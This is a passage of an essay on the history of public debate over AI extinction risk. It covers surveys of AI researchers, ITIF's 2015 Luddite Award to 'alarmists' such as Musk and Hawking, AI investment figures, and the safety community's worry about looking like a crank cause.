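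Etzioni's poll did not ask whether superintelligence would be a threat, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out in their reply. They explained that he had reached his headline by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferring that anyone who chose a later date saw no threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom also thought the dates in his own survey were too early. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) also described those dates as too early, and argued that research should start soon because it would probably take several decades.

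Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline. They also noted that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey, at least 15 people, had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. That is fair evidence of concern, though "on balance bad" could include harms far short of extinction. They went too far in calling the two surveys "entirely consistent", because a quarter of Etzioni's fellows thought superintelligence would never come and so would reject the first step of Bostrom's argument. Etzioni's published response praised his poll for offering "unique data" but did not explain how a question about dates could measure beliefs about danger.

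In early 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making venture, was preparing to fund research on AI risk. He and his colleagues asked to speak privately with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and made a particular effort to find critics. They held 25 conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and those who had a view were generally supportive.

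But a few prominent people who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk to Karnofsky, and researchers may be polite to someone who is about to give out grants. His conversations are better evidence that most researchers had no settled opinion than that they agreed with him. Russell had also written that senior people who had never voiced concern in public privately thought the issue needed serious attention.

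### The later surveys

Much larger surveys followed. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes in general was 5%, the same as in a smaller survey Grace led in 2016, one year after Naam's article.

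In 2023, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Just over half called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Slate Star Codex had pointed out the same pattern in the 2016 answers. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

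Some prominent researchers again declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined because he thought the questions took the existential-risk point of view for granted. Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation had mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. It is a weaker reply to Dietterich's complaint, since a question about extinction may lead someone who has never considered the matter to write down a small round number.

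O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities. Their survey of 4,260 researchers, from the summer of 2024, is the largest so far. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and 4% named keeping AI under control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

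These results don't contradict Grace's, since people can think a disaster has a small chance of happening and still worry more about other problems. Together the surveys suggest that a typical researcher gave extinction a low but nonzero probability and spent little time worrying about it.

The newest survey suggests that AI researchers have become more concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

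### What expertise in AI shows about its future

Even if every AI researcher had been calm in 2015, readers would still have needed to know whether building AI makes someone good at predicting it. Building AI clearly helps someone judge what present systems can do, but Grace and her colleagues found signs that it helps much less with predicting the future. They asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

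The researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Nine months after the survey, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Technical knowledge does not seem to give experts much advantage over good generalists. In 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting world events. Participants estimated the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.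 The experts expected success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

Greater knowledge of AI has been associated with more worry about extinction. In a 2022 study that Grace and her colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A reader who trusts a good forecasting record more than technical knowledge could reasonably take some comfort from the lower figure, but if Naam's objection were right, the AI experts should have been the less worried group.

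If AI researchers are poor guides to the distant future of AI, Hawking, a physicist, has even less claim to be believed on his reputation alone. Alexander complained in the comments on his post that some people distrusted worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant, which left nobody to trust. Another commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it would leave readers with no reliable testimony in either direction, and so no reason to feel reassured.

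A writer at Econlib (2017) who admitted knowing nothing about AI reached a similar conclusion from the disagreement itself. He wrote that he would not relax until people like Hawking, Musk and Bostrom did. He was too generous in counting them all as experts, but his reasoning also applies to AI researchers alone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that prominent figures in the field put the risk anywhere from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Because the possible loss is everyone's life, the objection works only if nearly all researchers agree that the chance is negligible, and no survey has found that.

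Researchers also had a stake in how the public saw their field. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, because disappointed funders withdrew their money. Talk of extinction threatened the field by raising expectations and inviting restrictions. Deep learning had only just begun to succeed, and Krueger suspected that its leaders did not want to hear that success might be dangerous. The safety institutes had the opposite interest, since they raised money to work on the danger. One of Alexander's readers observed that people who expect powerful AI are also more likely to enter the field, which could make some researchers too ready to believe in superintelligence.

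These interests are a reason to give extra weight to people who spoke against their own interest, as Russell did when he warned about the field in which he had made his name. Having an interest does not show that anyone was wrong or insincere.

By 2026, many of the people giving warnings had built the systems. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training large models there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

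Nobody can dismiss these two as outsiders, so a critic has to question their judgement or motives. Some critics now say such warnings are a way for AI companies to advertise how powerful their products are. Coxon, who had just quit his job at one of those companies, denied that this was a marketing stunt.

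## The Luddite Award for "alarmists"

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought the warnings could do harm whether or not the people giving them knew anything about AI. He feared that frightening talk would make AI research lose its funding. In December 2015 ITIF nominated the "alarmists" for its annual Luddite Award, and they won a month later.

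ITIF, founded in 2006, advises policymakers on technology and considers innovation "almost always a force for good". Its revenue in 2015 was about $3.4 million, roughly what AI Impacts estimated for the whole field of AI safety that year, though ITIF also worked on broadband, trade and much else. A handful of technology companies supplied most of its money, according to *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a hostile post on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine Ubiquity. ITIF's *Our Supporters* now lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, but it doesn't show who donated in 2015.

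Such donors have an obvious interest in AI research. But ITIF also nominated opponents of genetically modified food and red light cameras, so it was hardly inventing a principle to please its donors. It defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Price's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015). ITIF had sided with Musk in the 2014 award, which went to four American states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015).

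### The debate of 30 June 2015

Six months before the nominations, ITIF held a public debate in Washington. The invitation, ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), asked whether the sky was really falling. Atkinson appeared with Stuart Russell, MIRI executive director Nate Soares, and roboticists Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. The panel was not stacked against people worried about AI, since Russell sat on the Future of Life Institute's board and both he and Veloso had grants from it, according to Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*.

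Soares said, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" FedScoop (2015), a news site about government technology, reported his complaint that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went each year into making machines more capable, while very little time went into making them conform to humanity's goals. Russell said that whether AI became a threat depended on whether people made it one. He compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, which also came from innovation, and warned of a point after which the damage could not be undone. He thought it would be hard to give machines the right goals, partly because people do not agree on their own values.

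Arkin did not trust his colleagues to handle this alone. "We are an arrogant crew," he said. After the debate he suggested that researchers applying for grants from the US National Science Foundation should explain the social implications of their work, though no ethics panel would judge what they wrote. Veloso was the most doubtful about superintelligence. She did not expect anyone to combine language, planning and all the other abilities in one machine, and she said every technology carries some danger, even a hair dryer. But she wanted more money for research on building protections into AI.

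Atkinson agreed with the main request. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* reports his view that work on safety precautions should already be happening, and InsideSources, a news service, reports that he supported funding it. He also wanted to double or triple AI research. But he rebuked the other panelists for earlier public statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die", and he accused some of them of advocating Luddism.

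Soares replied that even a five per cent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal". Atkinson could have answered that the chance was far below five per cent, but that would have shifted the argument from tone to the size of the danger. His position also had a practical difficulty, since people who want money for protection against a danger usually have to describe it.

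Soares conceded that the coverage was often sensational, and said he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator. ITIF also invoked the Terminator, mentioning *Terminator: Genisys* and two other films of that year in its invitation and ending its account of the debate with a joke about Sarah Connor, the heroine of the series.

### Nominees, vote and result

On 21 December ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and opened a public online poll. One nomination was for "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", among whom ITIF named Musk and Hawking. Musk's company SpaceX launched and landed a rocket the same day, and several of ITIF's critics enjoyed the coincidence.

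The other nine entries named people who had banned, limited or fought a particular product or practice, or who wanted to. California's governor, for example, had vetoed radio chips in driving licences, and Wyoming had, in ITIF's words, outlawed citizen science. The "alarmists" had not blocked anything, and theirs was the only entry based entirely on what people had said.

ITIF announced the result on 19 January 2016, after a month of voting. The "alarmists" came first with 27% of the vote, a clear lead in a field of ten. The announcement did not include the number of votes, and the voters were self-selected, so the result is no guide to public opinion.

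Many reports said that Musk and Hawking had won. On the science and culture site Inverse, Patel named them and Steve Wozniak as the winners, then admitted that the award had technically gone to "alarmists", a group ITIF described as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". But ITIF had used Musk and Hawking as its examples from the start, and its announcement of the result quoted Atkinson on both of them, so the confusion was largely ITIF's fault.

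Reporters also confused the winning entry with the campaign against autonomous weapons. "Advocates seeking a ban on 'killer robots'" were a separate nominee and did not win. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, wrote that Musk and Hawking headed the "alarmists" because they had signed the weapons letter in July. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* for The Independent, counted the letter's signatories among the winners. The mistake was easy to make because ITIF had named Hawking under both entries.

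ITIF's case against the weapons campaign was different from its case against the "alarmists". According to Gizmodo Australia, ITIF argued that robots would keep soldiers out of danger and might kill fewer civilians if programmers could make them attack only known combatants. The campaigners fit ITIF's definition of a Luddite much better than the winners did, because they were trying to stop a technology.

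### ITIF's argument

Atkinson made roughly the following argument in the nominee report, in the announcement of the result and, at greater length, in a report the next June.

1. When famous people talk about doomsday, they frighten the public and officials.
2. Frightened people are less willing to support AI research. Funding could "dry up", except for money to control AI, because no legislator wants to be "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".
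3. With less research AI develops more slowly, and so incomes, health care and the environment improve more slowly too.
4. Fully autonomous machines are "more like a century than a decade" away, so worrying about them now brings no benefit to set against these costs.

The third step is reasonable if AI is as useful as ITIF expected. Most of the people ITIF criticised, including Hawking and Russell, agreed that AI could be that useful.

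The fourth step is much weaker. Atkinson wrote that the long wait "should not be debatable", but at his own debate six months earlier, the panellists' estimates for when superhuman machines would arrive had ranged from 5 to 150 years. He had also agreed at the debate that safety work should begin. Someone can consistently support research on a distant danger while disliking alarming talk about it, but they can't then use the distance as an argument against the people asking for that research.

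In the later report, *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) wrote that people would be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich". He argued that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress outside deep learning was only modest, and that people would never build intelligent machines unless the machines were largely safe. He wanted governments to deal with risks "if and when they arise".

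That is a sensible rule for mistakes that people can survive and correct. It doesn't help in the case Bostrom described, a machine that nobody can switch off, and it assumes that builders can tell beforehand whether a machine is safe. Yet the same report recommended much more public money for AI research, including research to make AI safer and more transparent. Soares had asked for something very similar.

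ITIF made a larger concession when it gave the award. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," Atkinson said of Musk and Hawking. He added that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk. He told the technology site CNET, in a remark ITIF (2016) reproduced, that Musk was "the antithesis of a Luddite" and that it was not wrong to ask for safe and responsible development, but that "the problem is their tone scares people."

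By ITIF's own account, then, its two main examples did not meet its definition. ITIF was left with the charge that they had given real Luddites "aid and comfort," a phrase Americans know from the treason clause of their constitution. Atkinson's argument about the effects of public alarm deserved an answer, but the name of the award was ridicule.

### The replies

Russell and Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They wrote that the aim was to keep AI research going by making sure AI stayed beneficial. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the science behind computers and automatic control, had also seen problems in superhuman machines. If those two, Gates and Musk were all Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning".

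They also reversed Atkinson's argument about public confidence. They thought AI research was more likely to lose support through an accident, like the "Flash Crash" on the stock market, and that safety research would make such an accident less likely. On autonomous weapons, they noted that biology and chemistry had flourished after governments banned biological and chemical weapons.

They were less fair in citing thousands of AI researchers who had signed the year's two open letters. The January letter was so mild that people who thought the danger overblown had signed it, and the July letter was about weapons. The signatures show wide support for safety research, but not that many researchers shared the fears ITIF was complaining about.

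Andrew Maynard, who taught at Arizona State University's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, replied on The Conversation in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (2015). He cited two European Environment Agency reports on harms, such as those from asbestos and PCBs (industrial chemicals), that grew because people had ignored early warnings. A list of ignored warnings that came true cannot show how often warnings come true. ACM Ubiquity's post listed counterexamples, including scares about vaccines and genetically modified crops, and its author shared ITIF's impatience with them.

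Maynard thought Musk might be too fond of technology. Musk had just helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit research company with $1 billion in promised funding. Maynard described OpenAI as an attempt to make AI safer by speeding it up.

ACM Ubiquity's post was the angriest of the three. It compared the Luddite Award to the Golden Fleece Award, which Senator William Proxmire gave out from 1975 to 1988 to shame what he considered wasteful spending. Proxmire often chose publicly funded research, and Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull believed that the fear of humiliation had made researchers avoid risks. So ITIF had adopted a method with a record of discouraging the risk-taking it wanted to promote. The post argued that the honest response to an exaggerated worry is to point out the error, and that an insult only hardens the other side.

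He did not entirely follow his own advice. He complained that Atkinson had, to his knowledge, made no substantive contribution to science or technology. Critics had raised the same objection against Musk and Hawking when they spoke about AI, and it is no better an answer to Atkinson's argument about funding.

The insult also rested on doubtful history, because even the original machine-breakers may not have been Luddites in ITIF's sense. They were skilled textile workers who used machines themselves, and The Conversation later explained that their quarrel was with industrialists who were destroying their way of life.

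### Whether the money dried up

Atkinson's prediction is easier to check than most claims in this dispute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives annual worldwide corporate investment in AI, counting private funding, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Billions of US dollars |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 53.7 |
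| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

Investment in AI rose by a third in 2015, the year for which "alarmists" won the Luddite Award, and by another third in 2016. By 2025 it was about 23 times as high as in 2015. It fell substantially only in 2022 and 2023, when rising interest rates were hurting technology companies in general. Bengio and Hinton were warning the public about AI in 2023, and investment recovered the following year.

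Spending in 2026 has been higher still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the whole year. Not all of this is for AI, and the figures aren't directly comparable with Stanford's, but they make it hard to argue that fear has deprived the industry of investment.

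Atkinson also worried about public funding, which corporate figures don't measure. The evidence on government spending is less complete, but it gives his worry little support. In 2025, China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. ITIF lists among its successes an executive order by President Trump that reflected its calls for more federal support for the AI industry. Researchers do not seem to have left the field either, since invitations to the 2024 survey of AI researchers went to roughly 100,000 of them.

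Investment might have grown even faster if Musk and Hawking had kept quiet, but any such effect was too small to see in a 23-fold rise, and Atkinson had described a drought. He seems to have overestimated how much investors care about the public mood. They put money into AI when it began to yield products that people would pay for, and the warnings about extinction may even have encouraged some of them.

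The warnings also brought money into AI directly. Musk backed OpenAI partly because he feared what AI might become, and in March 2025 the company raised $40 billion. Money for controlling AI also did not crowd out money for building it. In 2015 the safety field spent about $1 for every $7,700 that companies invested in AI, or about $1 for every $1,900 if Musk's $10 million gift is included.

### Asking for safety and asking for a halt

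ITIF called two different groups "alarmists." Soares and Russell wanted more research and did not ask anyone to stop building AI. The weapons campaigners wanted governments to ban one use of it. Most of the people called "alarmists" in 2015 proposed nothing that would have required anyone to stop what they were doing.

Opposing a technology is not always foolish either. An ACM Ubiquity article mentioned the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and asked whether the treaty's supporters were Luddites too.

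Maynard's article contains a case that is harder to classify. In December 2015, the month of ITIF's nominations, the American and Chinese academies of sciences and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on human gene editing. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing, which makes changes that children inherit, in patients "unless and until" researchers had settled the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

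The summit's organisers went further than requesting safety research, because they told doctors to wait. But the hold covered only one use of gene editing, and they set conditions for lifting it. Research could satisfy the first condition, but broad agreement might never come, in which case the hold would amount to a ban. Under ITIF's definition the organisers were holding back a new technology, but it would be odd to call three national academies of science Luddites.

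Of the celebrity warnings about AI, Musk's came closest to this. In October 2014 he suggested national and perhaps international oversight, though he didn't say what a regulator should forbid. Demands to wait have since become more common, even among AI researchers. More than half of the researchers in the November 2026 survey would count as Luddites under ITIF's 2015 definition.

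## The fear that publicity would make AI safety look like a crank cause

Robert Atkinson thought alarming publicity would hurt AI research, and some people in the safety community thought it would hurt their work too. They needed help from AI researchers, and a researcher who first saw the subject alongside a picture of a Terminator might never take it seriously. AI safety would then become a crank cause, one that experts dismiss without hearing the arguments because of who supports it or how it sounds.

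People worried about looking like cranks before Musk and Hawking spoke up, so the headlines of 2014 and 2015 were only partly responsible for the fear. The fear also only partly explains why the community stayed away from the general public for years afterwards, since people usually gave other reasons for avoiding publicity.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises.

1. Newspapers simplify the warning. A claim about machines with badly chosen goals becomes a claim about a robot uprising.
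2. The simplified claim sounds absurd, especially to people who build AI and know how little their programs can do.
3. AI researchers judge the cause by the simplified claim, because they all see the news and few of them read Bostrom's book.
4. Researchers who find the cause absurd, or who expect their colleagues to, stay away from it.
5. The cause needs those researchers more than it needs public support.

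The conclusion is that publicity does the cause more harm than good.

Reporters simplified the warning, as they did with the January 2015 open letter. Whether researchers found it absurd depended on which part they heard. They could evidently take the prospect of human-level machines seriously and still laugh at the image of a robot with a gun. Tegmark wrote in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting thought human-level machines were more likely than not within our lifetime. Those researchers had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject, so they weren't typical.

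A little evidence suggests that researchers judged the cause by its reputation. One AI researcher, writing while the controversy was fresh, described how others reacted on social media to a talk by Bostrom. Some treated him like a crank who should not get a hearing, complaining that such a forum lent him credibility he did not deserve. Others asked for open minds but did not endorse his ideas. The writer assumed that most of the field had shrugged and gone back to work.

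Even a young academic who privately agreed with Bostrom might avoid the subject for fear of what a hiring committee would think. This fear is harder to overcome than disbelief, because persuading researchers one at a time doesn't change what each of them thinks the others believe.

The fifth premise, that researchers mattered more than the public, was reasonable in 2014, when the work consisted of mathematics and computer science and only a handful of people were doing it. It is weaker if the danger calls for laws or treaties, since those need politicians and voters.

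Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion depends on numbers nobody had. Suppose a hundred researchers read a silly article about AI risk. Ten get curious and look up the book, and thirty decide the subject is nonsense. The article has done net harm only if more than ten of those thirty would otherwise have come across a careful version of the argument later and taken it seriously.

### Bad laws and offended researchers

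People who disliked the publicity often had two other worries, which are easy to confuse with the fear of looking like cranks.

Another worry was that newspapers would frighten officials into passing clumsy laws about a technology that did not yet exist. Officials seldom legislate against a danger they find ridiculous, so people with this worry expected the publicity to be too persuasive, whereas those who feared looking like cranks expected it to put people off. Both fears could be justified if the same headline alarmed ministers but seemed ridiculous to computer scientists.

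The other worry was that researchers would feel accused. Anyone who warns that AI might destroy humanity implicitly criticizes the people who build it, however politely. Peter Norvig of Google remarked that people had suddenly gone from outrage at the apparent failure of AI research to outrage at its possible success. Accurate reporting would not remove this grievance, and researchers might resent the warning more once they understood it.

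The remedies differ too. Better articles and more respectable spokespeople would help against ridicule, but they would not help a researcher who felt accused, and they might bring regulation closer by making the danger more believable.

### Karnofsky's essay of 2016

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest statement of this fear from the time in a 2016 essay for the Open Philanthropy Project. In it, he announced that AI risk would be one of the organization's major priorities that year, so he was not raising the fear to justify avoiding the subject. He estimated at least a 10% chance within 20 years of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

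Karnofsky thought it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". Publicizing the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate media stories, and he believed it already had "to some degree". Such stories could bring premature or counterproductive regulation. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

In Karnofsky's account, researchers turn hostile because they fear that excessive public alarm will lead to bad laws, not because the cause has been ridiculed. His concern about research was closer to the fear of looking like a crank cause. He wrote that if funders encouraged particular lines of work without enough advice from leading AI researchers, people might take all research on the risks "less seriously". In that case, weak research would damage the cause's reputation, regardless of press coverage.

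The essay is good evidence of what a well-connected funder believed in 2016, but he named no article and no offended researcher, so it is weak evidence that the coverage had done the damage he feared. In private conversations he had met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, which had made him slightly more optimistic about the cause.

Karnofsky set out five principles for the work, and three of them follow fairly directly from these worries. He and his colleagues would keep the benefits of AI in view and "communicate accordingly". They would involve technical experts deeply, and he said they would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme if non-technical staff, rather than an expert panel, had chosen the winners. They would seek a lot of advice before making any large commitment. The other two principles, to prefer work that would be useful in many possible futures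 and to concentrate on the highest stakes, come from his uncertainty about the future and his aims as a philanthropist.

Fear of regulation affected his plans more than fear of ridicule did. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably do harm by slowing useful, low-risk systems or by driving research underground or abroad. He hesitated to pay people to think about the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. But he thought premature regulation was already "a live risk", so he was interested in funding credible public analysis of when governments should step in, even if the answer was that they should not do so for the foreseeable future.

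Karnofsky still discussed AI risk publicly in a series of blog posts. He hoped to increase interest in the risks without making AI look "more threatening than positive". He expected to make grants to support existing organisations, technical research, policy analysis and the training of new specialists. He left room for other opportunities but did not list a campaign to persuade the general public.

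### Caution before the headlines

The fear of looking like cranks predates the episode of 2014 and 2015. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and one of the founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, expressed it in November 2012. Hui (2012) reported in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* that Price said people tended to regard the danger from AI as "a flakey concern". The founders wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community". Price also took care to say that the danger lay in machines having interests that "don't include us", not in malice.

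Price said this to a news agency, so his worry about respectability did not keep him away from journalists. When the University of Cambridge announced the centre, it quoted a founder who wanted to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". The founder evidently thought a prestigious university could provide both.

The clearest decision to do less outreach also came before the episode. MIRI (2013) explained the decision in April 2013, after its leaders had spent dozens of hours on planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. For years MIRI had put much of its effort into reaching the public, especially through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Its leaders cut back because they were not sure that more outreach would achieve much, and because the Oxford and Cambridge institutes were starting to do it with "elite university prestige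 that MIRI cannot match".

The remark about prestige shows that MIRI's leaders were thinking about how their cause looked. But they believed the right institutions could attract good publicity, and they gave the November 2012 coverage of the Cambridge centre as their example. If they noticed the Terminator pictures in that coverage, they evidently didn't think the pictures spoiled it.

MIRI also had an idea for getting help from experts who thought the cause was strange. Essays on the long-term risks often failed to interest academics, MIRI wrote, because they were speculative and depended on assumptions that many academics didn't share. But any mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a well-stated mathematical problem, and might want to work on it without caring whether it mattered to the world. This was a way around the fourth premise. MIRI reported that the Fields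 Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of its draft results within hours.

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued the policy. It appeared in June, after Hawking's article in the Independent but before Bostrom's book and Musk's tweets. MIRI planned to reduce its outreach further and leave most of it to the institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, to Stuart Russell, and to others such as the writer James Barrat. MIRI wrote cheerfully that the university groups had enjoyed "substantial public outreach success". It had also heard that AI researchers were responding, partly because Russell had been talking to them at conferences, and were beginning to ask, "Okay, this looks important, but what is the technical research agenda?"

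The argument about cranks predicts the opposite. However, MIRI had heard the story second-hand and was about to raise money for the kind of research these people were supposedly requesting. The worst headlines had also not yet appeared. Still, the plan shows that MIRI was withdrawing from public outreach while it thought the outreach was going well.

### What the institutes did in 2015 and 2016

The Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 had no reporters, but it took place before most of the backlash, including Ng's remark about Mars and the Luddite Award. Musk's demon was already famous by then, so the organisers may have had the headlines of 2014 in mind. They gave candour as their reason for keeping reporters out. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a forum post from that time, noted that the organisers had not made the meeting public until it was over. The writer was delighted by the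 list of famous guests and looked forward to another extraordinary year for AI risk "going mainstream". Wanting the subject to become well known was compatible with keeping one meeting private.

Nate Soares took over MIRI in June 2015 and answered questions from the public in his second week. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015), he described "a huge wave of interest" in the year since *Superintelligence*, thanks in large part to the Future of Life Institute and its Puerto Rico meeting. He did not know whether it would last. He could imagine billions of dollars flowing into the field within five years, or looking back on the interest as a nice fad.

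When asked about MIRI's biggest success, Soares mentioned its part in getting the problem "onto the world stage". The largest change he planned was more contact with mainstream academics. He measured MIRI's progress by counting such things as papers, conferences and researchers, and did not list press coverage or public opinion. Less than three weeks later, he complained about Terminator pictures at the ITIF debate, so the coverage did irritate him. But he had not treated it as a reason to avoid attention when he answered questions about MIRI's plans.

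The Future of Life Institute was even happier with the year. According to its *2015 a year in review* (2015), relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico meeting. If so, the headlines of 2014 cannot have driven many researchers out of AI safety, though they could have discouraged people from entering it.

In another public question session, in October 2016, MIRI's staff said they were probably doing more outreach than before. Their research was growing faster, so outreach took up a shrinking share of their time, roughly one hour for every six of research. They now spent more of their outreach time talking to AI groups and less spreading ideas among "intellectuals and futurists". They had come to agree that researchers mattered more than the public, because researchers had become easier to interest and people at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were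 often better placed than MIRI to talk to sceptics.

Others answered the caricature in public. In April 2016, three months after the Luddite Award, Huw Price told a British parliamentary committee that it did "not seem alarmist" to say that human-level AI might be only decades away. He warned that the problem should not be put off because it seemed "too much like science fiction". He wanted a standing body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. Karnofsky might well have approved, since Price proposed monitoring and advice but no restrictions. In November, Dafoe and Russell corrected the media in their reply to Etzioni, writing that the risk did not depend on "spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

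Of these people, only Karnofsky clearly took a warning about publicity from the episode. His view may have counted for more than the others' because he was about to hand out grants, and people who want money pay attention to what funders dislike. On the evidence from the time, the episode gave one important funder another reason for caution, but it did not start the caution or quiet the whole community. MIRI had already been withdrawing from public outreach for three years when Karnofsky wrote, and the Future of Life Institute was still seeking attention.

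### What participants remembered later

Most of the people who described a general reluctance to talk to the public did so in 2022 or later. By then AI had advanced much faster than many of them had expected, and several were arguing for a new strategy, which gave them a motive to make the old one look foolish. Their recollections are still useful for the reasons they give for the reluctance.

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who had been working at MIRI in 2014, listed reasons why machine-learning researchers who became worried rarely told their colleagues.

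- The subject sounds weird, and they don't want to look like weird outsiders.
- Their colleagues might hear it as an attack on the field.
- Most scientists have no practice in steering a technology or in deciding not to build something because of its long-term effects.

Bensinger discussed the fear of sounding weird, and so looking like a crank, and the fear that researchers would feel accused. He did not blame newspapers for either. He thought that AI researchers wanted their work to sound important but also wanted to sound serious, and that nobody could describe the future of AI accurately without sounding like a character from science fiction. If he was right, better journalism would not have helped much. He wanted people to say what they thought far more bluntly, partly because he believed Musk's remarks had done some good in 2014.

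In reply, a former researcher at a big technology company's AI laboratory recalled raising the subject over lunch. Colleagues saw it as a distraction. They also thought it was rude, because it implied that work they cared about was harmful, and low status, because it marked the speaker as one of the people from LessWrong, an internet forum closely associated with Yudkowsky, whose politics they distrusted. This is one person's memory of one workplace, but it fits the description of a crank cause fairly closely, with the stigma coming from the people associated with the idea rather than from comparisons with the Terminator.

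Another participant in the discussion said that talk of human-level machines had been embarrassing, much as talk of nuclear fusion can be, ever since the funding collapses that LeCun had complained about. A researcher who knew that history would have found even an accurate article about Bostrom's book embarrassing.

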